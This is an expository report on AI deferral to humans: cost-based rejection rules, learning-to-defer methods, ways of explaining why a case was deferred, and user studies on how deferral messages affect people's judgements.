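# Explaining to users why an AI system has deferred to a human

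## When an automated system passes a decision to a person

An automated system defers when it leaves a decision to a person instead of making it. Engineers build deferral into systems that are right about most cases but not all, and organisations ask for it where they do not want software to make the final decision, however accurate it is. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea to Chow's 1970 work on classifiers that may "reject" an input, meaning they return no answer for it.

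Deferral now takes four main forms. In selective prediction, a model answers only the cases it is likely to get right and passes the rest to a person. In a takeover request, an automated car signals the driver to resume driving. In a permission prompt, an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks by operating other software) requests its user's approval before taking an action. In an escalation, an AI system transfers a conversation or task to a human worker, as when a chatbot passes a customer to staff.

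Bondi and colleagues built a system that shows how much work deferral can save. It sorts photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti into those with an animal and those without, and it defers to a person on about 1% of them. They estimate that this would cut the number of images a conservation project has to check each month from 109,000 to about 1,000, and the time needed from 302 hours to about three. Overall accuracy still depends on how people judge those 1,000 images. Bondi and colleagues found that accuracy changed with what people were told on screen about the deferral, whereas most earlier researchers had assumed that people would judge deferred cases just as they would when working alone.

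### A claim that the system does not settle

An insurer might use a system that reads each claim, pays the clear ones and sends the rest to a claims handler. Suppose a customer claims for a kitchen floor ruined by water from a pipe. The policy covers damage from a pipe that bursts but not from one that has dripped for a year. The photographs could show either kind of damage, and there is no plumber's report, so the system leaves the claim for a handler to decide.

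Real insurers work in much this way. Lemonade, an American insurer whose customers file claims with a chatbot, reported that at the end of 2025 software was processing roughly 55% of its claims from start to finish. When the chatbot has no authority to settle a claim or detects grounds for concern, it assigns the claim to a human expert based on specialty, qualifications, workload and schedule. These details come from Lemonade's own annual report, which is good evidence of how the company divides the work but not of how well the arrangement performs.

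The handler in the example is the *receiver*, the person who must now decide or act. The customer is the *affected person*, whose case is being decided. One person can be both, such as a driver who gets a request to take over the car they are riding in. In the insurance case they are different people with different needs, and a supervisor has neither role but is accountable for the whole process.

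The handler needs to know what is still open (did the pipe burst or drip?), what the system has already checked, and what would settle the matter. The customer needs to know first that the claim is undecided, not refused, and then who will decide it, roughly when, and whether sending a plumber's report would help. The supervisor needs to know how many claims go to handlers each week, for which causes, and with what result, but has little use for the details of a single damaged floor. If handlers pay nearly every claim that lacked a plumber's report, the insurer may be asking for reports it does not need.

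A single message could not do all this. A list of risk indicators helps a handler, but showing it to claimants would insult those who are honest and help the others avoid detection. There is also a reason of principle for separate messages. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a review of AI agents, distinguishes the people affected by a system from those who delegate to it or operate it. Affected people may have done neither, so they need "separate channels for notice, contestation, and remedy". This applies to claimants, who are affected by the decision but neither delegated to the system nor operate it.

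Lemonade gives its claims handlers and its customers very different information. Handlers see instructions for next steps, coverage determinations where possible, alerts about suspicious activity and the customer's insurance history. On its public claims page, Lemonade tells customers that if a claim isn't approved instantly, "our AI hands over your claim to our devoted team of humans". It doesn't explain why. A general page could hardly do so, since the reason differs from claim to claim, but a message about a particular claim could.

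### Status and reason

The *deferral status*, a term from Bondi and colleagues, is the fact that the system has deferred, as in "A claims handler will decide this claim." The *deferral reason* is the stated cause, such as "We have no plumber's report." Both differ from the withheld prediction, which is the answer the system would have given had it not deferred. In this case, that might be a lean towards refusing to pay.

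The difference between telling people that a system has deferred and telling them why matters when reading the evidence. In their experiment, Bondi and colleagues showed people the deferral status, the model's prediction, both, or neither, but never a reason for the deferral. A designer therefore cannot learn from the result whether an explanation would have helped people's judgement more or less than the status did. Most experiments on deferral have the same limit.

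Some reasons are also more informative than others. The camera system defers whenever the model's score falls within a fixed range, so "the model was unsure" would be true of every image that reached a person, who would learn almost nothing from it beyond the status. The missing plumber's report is a more useful reason because the handler can act on it. Zhu and Cai list what agents need people to do: supply missing information or credentials, approve an irreversible action, resolve a conflict between policies, do a physical task, or take responsibility for a judgement. Each calls for a different response, so a receiver who learns only that "your input is required" has to work out which one applies before starting on the case.

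### Trust, reliance and calibrated trust

Much of the argument over what to tell people when a system defers is about trust, a word researchers have used for beliefs, attitudes, intentions and behaviour. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, proposed separating these. They define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability, and they treat reliance as behaviour. Beliefs about a system shape the attitude, and the attitude shapes an intention, but whether the person acts on that intention depends on circumstances, so trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance".

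A handler with sixty open files may doubt the system's reading of a policy but accept it because checking takes twenty minutes. Another may trust the system but still do the work by hand because they are confident in their own judgement. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) showed a similar gap between trust and reliance. They called AI tools error-prone but relied on them heavily because the tools were always available. One explained, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option."

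For this reason, a questionnaire about trust is weak evidence of what people will do, and even weaker evidence of whether they will do the right thing. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that directly measured whether people relied on AI appropriately. In the review, over-reliance means accepting wrong advice from an AI system, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. Twenty of the 22 experiments used novices, so the results may not hold when the receiver is a clinician or a claims handler. However, *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) points out that researchers treat calibrated trust and appropriate reliance as separate ideas but measure them in largely the same way, for instance by counting how often people follow the system.

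Deferral fits these definitions awkwardly, because at the moment of deferral there may be no advice to accept or reject. Reliance has not gone away, though. The handler relies on the system when taking over the facts it has extracted from the file, and the supervisor relies on it by leaving alone the claims that it settled without involving anyone. (Responding to an alert has a name of its own, compliance.)

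Trust is *calibrated* when it matches what the system can do. Overtrust exceeds the system's capabilities and can lead to misuse. Lee and See cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew failed to intervene after the automated navigation malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Undertrust, which they call distrust, falls short of the system's capabilities and can lead to disuse. For example, operators in paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

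Deferral can cause its own forms of overtrust and undertrust. The insurer's supervisor notices that the system sends doubtful claims to handlers, concludes that the claims it pays on its own must be sound, and stops checking samples of them. The deferrals encouraged this overtrust, because a system that visibly defers some cases can look careful about all of them. The handler may undertrust the system, because the only claims that reach the queue are those it could not settle. It would be natural to conclude from this unrepresentative sample that the system is poor, and to redo even the checks it had done correctly.

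The camera system's model was right on 97.8% of the images it kept and 57.7% of those it deferred, so no single level of trust could be right for both groups. Users need what Lee and See call *specificity*, which means trust that attaches to a particular function of the system, or to its state at a particular moment, rather than to the system as a whole. Lee and See also describe *resolution*, the degree to which trust changes when capability changes. A handler who trusts the system about equally when it matches a name to a policy and when it estimates the age of a leak has trust of low resolution, even if the average is about right.

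An explanation of deferral could aim to raise trust, lower it, or make it more accurate. An insurer might want to raise it, because a customer whose claim stalls may take the delay for a malfunction. Some evidence suggests that knowing the cause would limit the loss of trust. Lee and See report that a small fault with unpredictable results hurt trust more than a large but constant one, and that people kept relying on faulty automation if they knew of the fault beforehand. These findings concern faults, however, and a deferral may be the system working as intended. It is just as easy to argue for lowering trust where people already expect too much of the system, as the supervisor does.

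Lee and See advise designers to "design for appropriate trust not greater trust". If they are right, whether an explanation should raise or lower trust depends on how much the reader already trusts the system. One message may have to do both, raising trust in the system's check that the policy was in force and lowering it in the system's guess about the pipe. A rise in trust scores after an explanation would not count as success until someone had compared it with how well the system performs.

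The content of the reason also matters. Lee and See distinguish three kinds of information people base trust on: performance (how well the automation does), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers meant it for). Suppose the kitchen claim had gone to the handler only because it exceeded the amount the insurer lets software pay. That reason concerns purpose and has no bearing on performance. A handler who saw only the status might read it as doubt about the claim and trust the system's findings less without good reason.

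### What general design guidance asks for

*Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld and colleagues, 2019), a project based largely at Microsoft, condenses 168 recommendations from industry, the press and academic research into 18 guidelines, two of which are relevant to deferral. Under Guideline 10, "Scope services when in doubt", a system should seek clarification or fall back to a reduced service when it is uncertain about a user's goals. Under Guideline 11, "Make clear why the system did what it did", users should be able to get an explanation of the system's behaviour.

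An early draft of the list covered handing over to a person separately, with "fallback to a human where appropriate" and "informing the user when to take control". The team tried the draft on 13 products and features, found few applications of either, and merged both into guideline 10. They don't fit there perfectly. The final wording of guideline 10 concerns doubt about what the user wants, but in the kitchen claim the customer clearly wants to be paid and the doubt is about the pipe.

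These are guidelines, not findings about deferral. To test them, Amershi and colleagues asked 49 design practitioners to look for applications and violations in 20 popular products, including music recommenders, step counters, email filters and voice assistants, and to judge whether each guideline was relevant and clear. The practitioners found guideline 11 violated more often than most, sometimes because a product gave no explanation and sometimes because its explanation was too vague to use. That suggests a demand for reasons, but it doesn't show that a reason helps the person who takes over a case, because nobody in the study had to take one over.

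Microsoft's *Guidelines for human-AI interaction design*, a summary for practitioners, warns against using the guidelines as a simple checklist and expects designers to trade some off against others. Amershi and colleagues add that general guidelines may not be enough where mistakes are dangerous or regulation is strict, and they give finance, surgical robots and partly self-driving cars as examples of fields that may need guidelines of their own.

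## Why systems defer, and how the reason can be worked out

Most deferrals result from a comparison of two numbers or a condition that someone wrote into the software. A truthful explanation has to include that comparison or condition. This is hard because the same claim can reach a handler by different routes. The table lists five for the kitchen claim.

| Trigger | A truthful reason | What it implies about the claim |
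|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | "The evidence fits a burst pipe and a slow leak about equally well." | It is doubtful, at least on the evidence in the file |
| Unfamiliar input | "The system's training data had almost no claims involving underfloor heating." | It is unusual, though a person may find it easy |
| A human expected to do better | "Handlers have been right about claims like this more often than the system." | Little, since the system's own answer may well be right |
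| Fixed rule | "The claim is above the limit for automatic payment." | Only that it is large |
| User's request | "The customer asked for a person to decide." | Nothing |

Requests and fixed rules are the easiest reasons to report. A rule may set a spending limit, hold back an irreversible action (such as deleting a customer's records), or reserve a decision for a person because the law requires it. Someone wrote each rule before the claim arrived, and the software can record that it applied.

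The reason for a deferral is harder to identify when triggers overlap. For example, a claim above the payment limit may also be doubtful. If the software checks the limit first and stops there, it never estimates confidence, so the limit is the only reason for the deferral. If it checks both but reports only the limit, the handler has to discover the doubt without help.

### Chow's rule

Confidence is only ever low relative to a threshold, and Chow's rule derives that threshold from costs. Suppose that a wrong decision costs the insurer 500 dollars and a right one costs nothing. A handler's review costs 60 dollars and always reaches the right answer. Let p be the probability that the system's best answer is correct. Deciding automatically then has an expected cost of 500 × (1 − p), while deferring costs 60 whatever p is. Deferral is cheaper when

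500 × (1 − p) > 60, so 1 − p > 0.12, so p < 0.88.

The decision to defer depends only on the ratio, c, of the cost of a review to the cost of a wrong decision, which here is 60/500 = 0.12. With two possible answers, the system pays when the probability that the claim is valid exceeds 1 − c, refuses when it is below c, and defers in between. If a review cost more than 250 dollars, the system would never defer, because the more likely of two answers always has a probability of at least 50%.

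Real reviewers make mistakes. If the handler errs on 5% of claims, a deferral costs 60 + 0.05 × 500 = 85 dollars, and the threshold falls to 1 − 85/500 = 0.83. The system would then decide a claim with a top probability of 0.85 itself, though it would defer the same claim to a perfect handler. "The system was not confident enough" is therefore true but incomplete, because the confidence required depends on what reviews cost and how accurate the reviewers are.

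How often a system defers also depends heavily on the kind of case. In *Concisely Explaining the Doubt*, Fernandes and Rocha (2026) applied the same rejection cost to nine public data sets and got deferral rates from 1.3% to 71%. On a set of emails, their spam filter deferred 68%. It correctly classified 95% of the emails it kept, compared with 62% if it had classified them all.

A system can apply Chow's rule without knowing the exact value of p. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that when c is 0.2, the system only has to establish whether p is above 0.8, and it makes no difference whether p is 0.88 or 0.96. Engineers can therefore build a system that decides when to defer without estimating how likely it is to be right. Any confidence percentage in such a system's messages to users would be invented.

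Where a system does estimate probabilities, the estimates can be wrong, so a reason based on confidence describes the model's estimate directly and the claim only indirectly. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are exact, which they never are in practice. A model might report 0.92 on a group of claims but be right about only 80% of them. It would settle them all itself, at an expected cost of 100 dollars each, when deferring to even the fallible handler would have cost 85.

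Some designs leave out the cost of review and instead cap the share of cases that the model may pass to a human. The truthful reason is then a comparison with other cases, for example that this claim was among the 10% the model was least sure about.

### Doubtful cases and unfamiliar ones

A model's certainty can be low because the evidence supports more than one class, or because the case resembles nothing in the training data. *Explaining Reject Options of Learning Vector Quantization Classifiers* (Artelt, Brinkrolf and colleagues, 2022) treats both as grounds for rejection. The models in the paper store a few typical examples of each class, called prototypes, and give a new case the class of the nearest one. One of the paper's certainty measures takes the distance to the nearest prototype and the distance to the nearest prototype of any other class, then divides their difference by their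 sum.

A claim at distances of 5 and 5.4 scores 0.4/10.4, or about 0.04. A claim at distances of 100 and 108 scores 8/208, which is also about 0.04. The first sits between a typical burst pipe and a typical slow leak, while the second is nothing like either. A handler would want to weigh the evidence in the first file and find out what is odd about the second, but can't tell from the score which kind of claim it is. A designer who wants to give the right reason therefore has to keep the distances as well as the score.

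A system may also defer because it would explain its prediction poorly, even if the prediction itself is fine. *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (2025) proposes that systems defer when the explanation would be of low quality, which earlier rejection methods did not consider. It would be wrong to attribute such a deferral to low confidence.

### When the reason concerns the expert

In Chow's rule the reviewer is a fixed cost. Learning to defer uses data on how a particular person has actually decided. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, proved what the best policy is when every mistake costs the same, whoever makes it. Write x for the case, y for the true answer and m for the expert's answer. The system should defer when

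P(m = y given x) ≥ the largest P(y = k given x) over all possible answers k.

The system should defer when the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right about the case. A claim on which the model is 90% sure goes to a handler who is right about 95% of such claims. A claim on which the model is only 60% sure stays with the system if the handler would be right 55% of the time. In the first example, subtracting the review cost of 0.12 from the handler's 0.95 gives the earlier threshold of 0.83.

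To train such a system, Mozannar and Sontag treat deferral as one more possible answer. A model that chooses among ten answers gets an eleventh output for "defer". Each training example raises the output for the true answer, and also raises "defer" if the expert got that example right. On a new case, the system selects the option with the largest output. This procedure doesn't produce a reason for deferring. The "defer" output reflects how the expert has done on similar cases, so a large value may be unrelated to any defect in the file.

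The procedure can even produce a model that is weak by design. Mozannar and Sontag describe a population with two groups, in which the expert is perfect on the larger group and the model is too simple to handle both. The best arrangement fits the model to the smaller group and sends all of the larger one to the expert. If an insurer divided its work this way, "the system was unsure about your claim" might be true of every water-damage claim, but the real explanation would be that the insurer had assigned those claims to a human expert.

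Experts may also have information that the model lacks. A handler can call the customer and ask when the floor first felt damp. If this is why handlers do better, telling them so is useful because it directs them to seek that information.

An expert's accuracy changes over time too. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, whose specificity (the share of healthy patients they correctly cleared) fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. The paper's system accounts for such changes by using the expert's recent record when deciding whether to defer. In tests on photographs, chest X-rays and hate speech, it outperformed systems that ignored time, although the experts were simulated. Such a system might send a scan to a radiologist at eight o'clock but classify an identical scan itself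 at eleven. A truthful explanation of the eight o'clock deferral would include the radiologist's strong recent record, which can't be worked out from the image.

A user study in *Too Much of the Same* (2026) suggests that the expert's accuracy also changes with the mix of cases the system sends.

### When the reason concerns the queue

Reviewers' time is limited, and a deferred case delays whatever comes after it. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, build this into the threshold. In their typical set-up a language model generates several answers to a query, and the number that agree serves as a confidence level. The system defers when the model's accuracy at that level is below

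1 − M / (cost of a wrong answer),

where M is the cost of the review plus the expected cost of the extra delay that one more case adds to the queue.

With the insurer's figures and no backlog, M is 60 dollars and the threshold is 0.88, as before. (Saketos and colleagues assume, like the simplest version of Chow's rule, that experts are always right.) Suppose a storm leaves the handlers with a long queue, and another claim would add delays worth 90 dollars. M rises to 150 dollars and the threshold falls to 0.70, so the system settles a claim at 0.80 that it would have sent to a handler in a quiet week. If the queue is full, the system cannot defer at all. "Your claim needs specialist attention" would misdescribe the quiet-week deferral, which happened partly because a handler was free.

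Their method can also defer cases to learn how accurate the model is at each confidence level. This is unknown at the start, and the only evidence comes from cases that experts have finished reviewing. The method therefore uses a deliberately pessimistic estimate, which makes it defer more until the evidence builds up. Some early cases go to a person mainly because the organisation is still finding out how far to rely on the model. In tests on mathematics and medical exam questions, taking account of the queue for expert review made a large difference when experts could not keep up, and no difference otherwise.

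### Working out the reason for one claim

When the trigger is a model's certainty, someone has to work out which features of the case made it low. Suppose that the insurer's model combines three pieces of evidence into a score, with positive scores favouring a burst pipe and negative ones a slow leak:

score = 3 × report − 1.5 × staining + 1 × surge.

A plumber's report counts as +1 if it found a burst, −1 if it found a slow leak, and 0 if there is no report. Staining in the photographs and any surge in water use on the meter are each rated from 0 to 1. Under the standard logistic formula, a score of +2 or −2 makes one answer about 88% likely, so the system defers when the score is between −2 and +2 and answers when it is outside that range. The kitchen claim has no report, staining of 0.8 and a surge of 0.4. Its score is −0.8, which makes a slow leak 69% likely, so the system defers.

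**A counterfactual** is the smallest change to the case that would have led to an answer. Artelt and colleagues define it as the altered case that minimises the total size of the changes, subject to the certainty reaching the threshold. For the kitchen claim the search goes as follows:

1. Change only the photographs. The score can move between −1.1 and 0.4, so the system still defers.
2. Change only the meter reading. The score can move between −1.2 and −0.2, with the same result.
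3. Change both. The score stays between −1.5 and 1, which is still not enough.
4. Add a plumber's report. If it confirms a burst, the score is 2.2 and the system pays. If it confirms a slow leak, the score is −3.8 and the system refuses.

The explanation is that the system would have decided the claim if it had had a plumber's report. But two equally small changes are possible here, and they lead to opposite decisions. An algorithm that returned only the slow-leak version would nudge the handler towards refusing the claim. Artelt and colleagues acknowledge that counterfactuals are often not unique, and that the basic definition doesn't require a change to be plausible or possible for anyone to make. If a model used the age of the house, "if the house had been built later" could be a valid counterfactual but no use to anybody.

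In *Even if*, Artelt and Hammer (2022) propose the opposite kind of statement, a *semifactual*, which describes a substantial change that would have made no difference. Even if the photographs had shown the heaviest possible staining, the score would have been −1.1 and the claim would still have gone to a handler. Knowing this could save the customer from sending more photographs. They also recognise an "evil" use, persuading people that nothing they do could change the outcome.

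**A local model** helps when the system is too complicated for such arithmetic. *Model Agnostic Local Explanations of Reject* (Artelt, Visser and Hammer, 2022) describes a method that needs no access to the system's internals. It makes many slightly altered copies of the deferred case, runs each through the system and records whether the system deferred. It then fits a simple model, such as a small decision tree, to predict those results. The explanation is either the features the tree uses or a counterfactual computed from the tree. The copies need to include some on which the system does not defer. If none of the altered kitchen claims included a plumber's report, for example, the system would defer on all of them, and the tree could not show which features led to the deferral.

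A **minimal sufficient set** is a set of facts that guarantees deferral whatever the rest of the file contains. If the report is fixed at "none" and the other evidence varies freely, the score stays between −1.5 and 1. The system always defers in that range, so the missing report is sufficient by itself. If the photographs and the meter reading are fixed instead and the report varies, the score can be anywhere from −3.8 to 2.2, so those two facts do not guarantee deferral.

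*Logic-based Explanations for Linear Support Vector Classifiers with Reject Option* (Rocha Filho, Rocha and colleagues, 2024) finds sets of this kind from which no fact can be dropped, though a different and smaller set may exist. Fernandes and Rocha's 2026 method uses integer programming to find the smallest set. It checks that the score stays within the deferral range when all the features left out of the set take the values that push the score furthest up, and again when they take the values that push it furthest down. The method works only for linear models, which add up weighted features as the insurer's does.

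### Tests on planted causes

Researchers need to know the real cause to test whether an explanation identifies it. Artelt and colleagues therefore created a known cause by adding random noise to 30% of the features in medical and chemical data sets. They selected the cases that the model had accepted before the noise was added and rejected afterward, then counted how many of the noisy features each explanation included.

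Counterfactuals for the prototype models recovered between 45% and 100% of the planted causes on average, depending on the data set and the certainty measure. A high recovery rate can be misleading, because an explanation that names every feature is bound to include the noisy ones. On the breast-cancer data, which has 30 features, counterfactuals based on distance from the decision boundary changed about four features and recovered 45% of the planted causes. Those based on estimated probabilities recovered all of them but typically changed 26 features, so they did little to isolate the cause.

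Local models did worse. The features that the tree relied on included 18% to 58% of the planted causes, and counterfactuals computed from the tree included 4% to 50%. These explanations were short, which is partly why they missed causes. *I do not know! but why?* (Artelt, Visser and Hammer, 2023) later extended the approach to semifactuals and other explanations by example, with benchmarks on six data sets.

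Sufficient sets need no such test, because their guarantee is mathematical, but they can be very long. On the spam data, Fernandes and Rocha's smallest sets for deferred emails averaged 44 of the 57 features. Anchors, a popular method that builds if-then rules by sampling and offers no guarantee, averaged about two. For deferred images of handwritten digits, the smallest sets averaged 533 of 784 pixels, while Anchors returned rules containing no pixels. Deferrals tend to need longer explanations than decisions, because the facts must keep the score from rising too high and from falling too low.

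The 2026 method's clearest gain is in speed. It explained a deferred digit in about 0.17 seconds, while the earlier logical method took more than a minute. Its feature sets were also usually somewhat smaller. On heart-disease data, however, they averaged 6.84 features, compared with 6.61 for the earlier method. This should be impossible if both methods explained the same deferrals correctly and the 2026 method always found the smallest set.

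None of these papers includes a user study. Artelt and colleagues say that such measurements can't show whether the explanations help anyone, and they leave testing with users to future work. A handler might well prefer an explanation that names two features and is usually right to one that names 44 and is guaranteed to be right.

### Faithful reasons and plausible ones

A stated reason is *faithful* if it names what produced the deferral. Plausibility is a poor guide to faithfulness, even in very small models. Rocha Filho and colleagues give an example with two features, one weighted 2 and the other −0.8. In the case they examine, the feature weighted −0.8 determines the result by itself, whatever the value of the other, although it would be natural to cite the feature with the larger weight.

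Agreement with the system is also not enough to show that a local model has found the reasons for a deferral. In one of Artelt and colleagues' tests, the local model agreed with the original system about every deferral it had to explain, but its most important features included only 18% of the planted causes.

Language models make the problem harder to notice because they write fluently. Suppose the kitchen claim went to a handler only because it exceeded the payment limit. If someone gives a language model the file and asks why the system did not settle the claim automatically, it might well answer that the photographs are unclear and there is no plumber's report. Both statements are true, but neither is why the claim went to a handler. The customer may then pay for a plumber's report, expecting an immediate decision, and wait just as long.

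The queue-based rule of Saketos and colleagues takes only the confidence level and the state of the queue as inputs, not the query or the answer, so the content of a case cannot fully explain why the system deferred. A difficult query may well have lowered the confidence level, but that cannot explain why the same level led to a deferral this week and not last week.

One remedy is to explain a deferral by what triggered it. *L2loRe* (Punzi, Pellungrini and Giannotti, 2024) measures how far a case is from its nearest counterfactual, an altered version of the case that would get a different answer, and rejects the case if the distance is too small. The counterfactual that triggers the rejection also explains it. The results are preliminary, and the paper leaves explaining why a particular person was the better choice to future work.

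A simpler precaution is to have the software record the trigger, score, threshold and queue length when it defers, and to have the language model write its explanation only from that record. None of the papers discussed here tested reasons written by a language model, so it is unclear how often a model would still add a cause that isn't in the record.

Designers can check a stated reason by changing the fact it names and running the case again. If the system still defers on the kitchen claim after someone adds a plumber's report to a copy of the file, the missing report was not the whole reason, though it may have been part of it. If the claim was both doubtful and over the limit, the system would still defer after either trigger was removed alone, and the check would wrongly suggest that neither was a reason.

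## What the person who receives the case should be shown

Researchers usually evaluate a deferral system without asking anyone to use it. They collect answers from the system and from people working alone on the same cases, then count the system's answer on the cases it would keep and the person's answer on the cases it would defer. Suppose an insurer's system keeps 900 of 1,000 claims and decides 96% of them correctly, and handlers working alone decided 80% of the other 100 correctly. The estimated total is 864 + 80 = 944 correct decisions. But those handlers had never heard of the system. If the message "The system has deferred this claim" made them more careful, or more reluctant to pay, the real total would be different. The best threshold for deferring would also be different, because it depends on how accurate the handlers are.

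Two experiments with live participants tested whether people decide deferred cases as they would without AI, and neither found that they do. The message helped in one and led to a new kind of error in the other.

### Telling people that the system has deferred

Bondi and colleagues recruited 198 people online, taught them to read photographs from the Serengeti cameras, and told them that an AI model would assist and sometimes defer. After ten practice photographs, nine of which the model had classified correctly, each participant judged 80 more on a scale from "definitely no animal" to "definitely animal". The model had deferred on all 80, but participants did not know this. The screen gave no information about the model for 20 photographs, only the message "AI model deferred" for another 20, only a prediction such as "AI model predicts no animal present" for 20 more, and both for the rest.

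Participants were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% with the deferral status alone. On average, showing the status raised accuracy from 57.4% to 60.4%, while showing the prediction lowered it from 60.2% to 57.8%. From these averages, accuracy works out to about 56% with the prediction alone and 59% with both, so adding the prediction cancelled most of the benefit of showing the status. The photographs were hard, and guessing would have scored 50%.

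The predictions did harm because the wrong ones lowered accuracy more than the correct ones raised it. Bondi and colleagues had chosen the photographs so that the model was right about exactly half of them. Compared with no message, a correct prediction shown by itself raised accuracy by 5.1 percentage points, while a wrong one lowered it by 8.7 points, to 41.9%, which is worse than guessing.

Bondi and colleagues' explanation is that people and the model tend to find the same photographs difficult. When the model is right, most people already agree with it, so showing its prediction can change few judgements. When it is wrong, more people disagree and can be misled. The published figures support this. With no message, about 34% of judgements went against the model when it was right and about 51% when it was wrong. Showing the prediction swayed roughly one in six of these dissenting judgements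 in both cases, so participants were no more gullible about wrong predictions than about right ones. However, they were more easily swayed when they had little confidence in their own judgement, which is likely in deferred cases.

The harm therefore depends on how often the model's prediction is right on deferred cases. If the gains and losses stayed the same size, showing the prediction would break even when the model was right about 63% of these cases, because 0.63 × 5.1 is about 0.37 × 8.7. Before the researchers balanced the set, the model was right about 57.7% of the photographs it deferred. At that rate, the loss would have been less than one point, compared with nearly two in the experiment. A designer deciding whether to show the system's answer therefore needs its accuracy on deferred cases. Its overall accuracy, which a vendor is likely to advertise, is little help.

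It is less clear why the status helped. Bondi and colleagues suspect that participants concentrated harder because they took it to mean the photograph was difficult, but they did not report how long people spent on each photograph. They also doubt that their results would hold for other data sets, other uses of AI, or people with different expertise. Two experts who work with the Serengeti photographs took the same survey. The status helped both, but the pattern across the four messages differed slightly from that of the other participants.

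The comparison is also a flawed test of the simulation assumption, because the 58.4% is an imperfect measure of how people perform with no AI involved. Participants saw the photographs that had no message during an experiment about an AI model, mixed in with others marked as deferred. Someone who had just seen "AI model deferred" might have assumed that a next photograph with no message was easy for the model.

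### When only part of the answer is missing

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, avoided this problem by measuring people's performance before introducing the AI. They recruited 259 clinicians in nine US states and gave them descriptions, based on real patients, of cases of acute respiratory failure to treat. This condition often results from pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). A patient may have several of these illnesses or none, and each has its own treatment. Every case therefore posed three questions, and the AI could answer some while deferring on others.

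Each clinician worked through three cases alone and then six with AI. For those six, 125 randomly chosen clinicians saw a score from 0 to 100 for every condition. The other 134 saw the same display, except that the words "the model defers to you" replaced the scores most likely to mislead them. The researchers identified these scores by checking the model's predictions against diagnoses that several physicians had made from the patients' records. About nine in ten of the withheld predictions were wrong. A real system could not choose so well, because it would not know the diagnoses. But this design separates the effect of being told about a deferral from how well a system decides when to defer.

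The results below are for the conditions on which the model's predictions were unreliable.

| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Correct diagnoses | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| Absent conditions diagnosed | 28% | 44% | 21% |
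| Present conditions missed | 39% | 44% | 46% |

Seeing the bad predictions lowered clinicians' treatment accuracy by 12 points, and withholding them recovered five. The remaining seven-point gap was not statistically significant. Deferral brought unneeded treatments back to the level of clinicians working alone, but missed treatments stayed significantly above that level. Clinicians who saw no score failed to treat patients with pneumonia about as often as clinicians who saw a wrongly low score. Jabbour and colleagues note that, for patients like these, missing a treatment may do more harm than giving an unnecessary one.

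They offer two explanations. Clinicians may have read the deferral as "no disease". Before starting, they had to select a statement confirming that the tool might or might not have predicted the condition, but passing that check doesn't guarantee that they kept it in mind. The other explanation is availability bias, the tendency to think something likely because it comes to mind easily. The clinician sees a high score for heart failure on the screen but has to think of pneumonia unprompted.

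The evidence for the "no disease" explanation is mixed. If clinicians had treated a deferral as a negative result, they should also have given fewer unneeded treatments than when working alone, but they did not (41% compared with 40% alone). They did, however, diagnose fewer conditions that were not present (21% compared with 28% alone).

The evidence for the rise in missed treatments also has limits. Jabbour and colleagues had registered diagnostic accuracy in advance as their main outcome, and it recovered almost completely. The rise in missed diagnoses from 39% to 46% was not statistically significant. Clinicians always did the cases without AI first, so practice or tiredness could explain part of any difference from that baseline.

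Prior experience with AI may matter. Among the 181 clinicians who had never used a decision support tool in their practice, missed treatments rose from 30% when working alone to 43% under deferral. Among the 78 who had used one, they rose from 35% to 37%. The comparison was exploratory and had no significance test, and the experienced group was older and included more men and more physicians. Profession is unlikely to explain the difference, since missed treatments rose by 11 points among physicians and 10 among nurse practitioners and physician assistants. People may learn through use that a blank is not an answer. If so, the risk is greatest in the first weeks after an organisation introduces a system.

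The deferring system probably still improved treatment overall compared with using no AI. Both groups saw the predictions that were mostly right, and on these cases treatment accuracy rose from 76% without AI to 83% in the deferral group. These cases outnumbered those with unreliable predictions by almost four to one in the pool. A hospital would also want to know that the remaining errors lean towards leaving patients untreated.

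### Why the two experiments differ

The difference is probably due mainly to what surrounded the message. With a photograph, there is only one question to answer, and a deferral leaves it entirely open. A clinician who sees scores for heart failure and COPD but a blank for pneumonia can deal with the two scores and feel that the case is finished. Jabbour and colleagues argue that results from all-or-nothing deferral do not carry over directly to systems that answer in part.

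How people entered their answers may also have mattered. Participants sorting photographs had to mark the scale for each one, and clinicians had to rate the likelihood of every diagnosis. But clinicians chose treatments from a list, so they didn't have to do anything to leave a treatment unselected. This would fit the finding that deferral affected treatments more clearly than diagnoses, though nobody has tested this explanation.

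The clinicians' results cast some doubt on the idea that the status helps by making people concentrate. Clinicians rated cases as slightly harder under deferral than when working alone (1.27 against 1.17 on a four-point scale) but were no more accurate, so a sense that the case is difficult is evidently not enough to improve their judgments.

Neither "AI model deferred" nor "the model defers to you" gives a reason, so the receiver has to guess why and could plausibly guess that there was nothing to report. In the clinicians' experiment, the researchers had no truthful reason to give, because they had selected the deferrals by looking up the diagnoses. A real system might have had one, such as "The X-ray suggests pneumonia but the blood tests do not." That would be hard to mistake for a negative result, but it is unknown whether it would have prevented the missed treatments.

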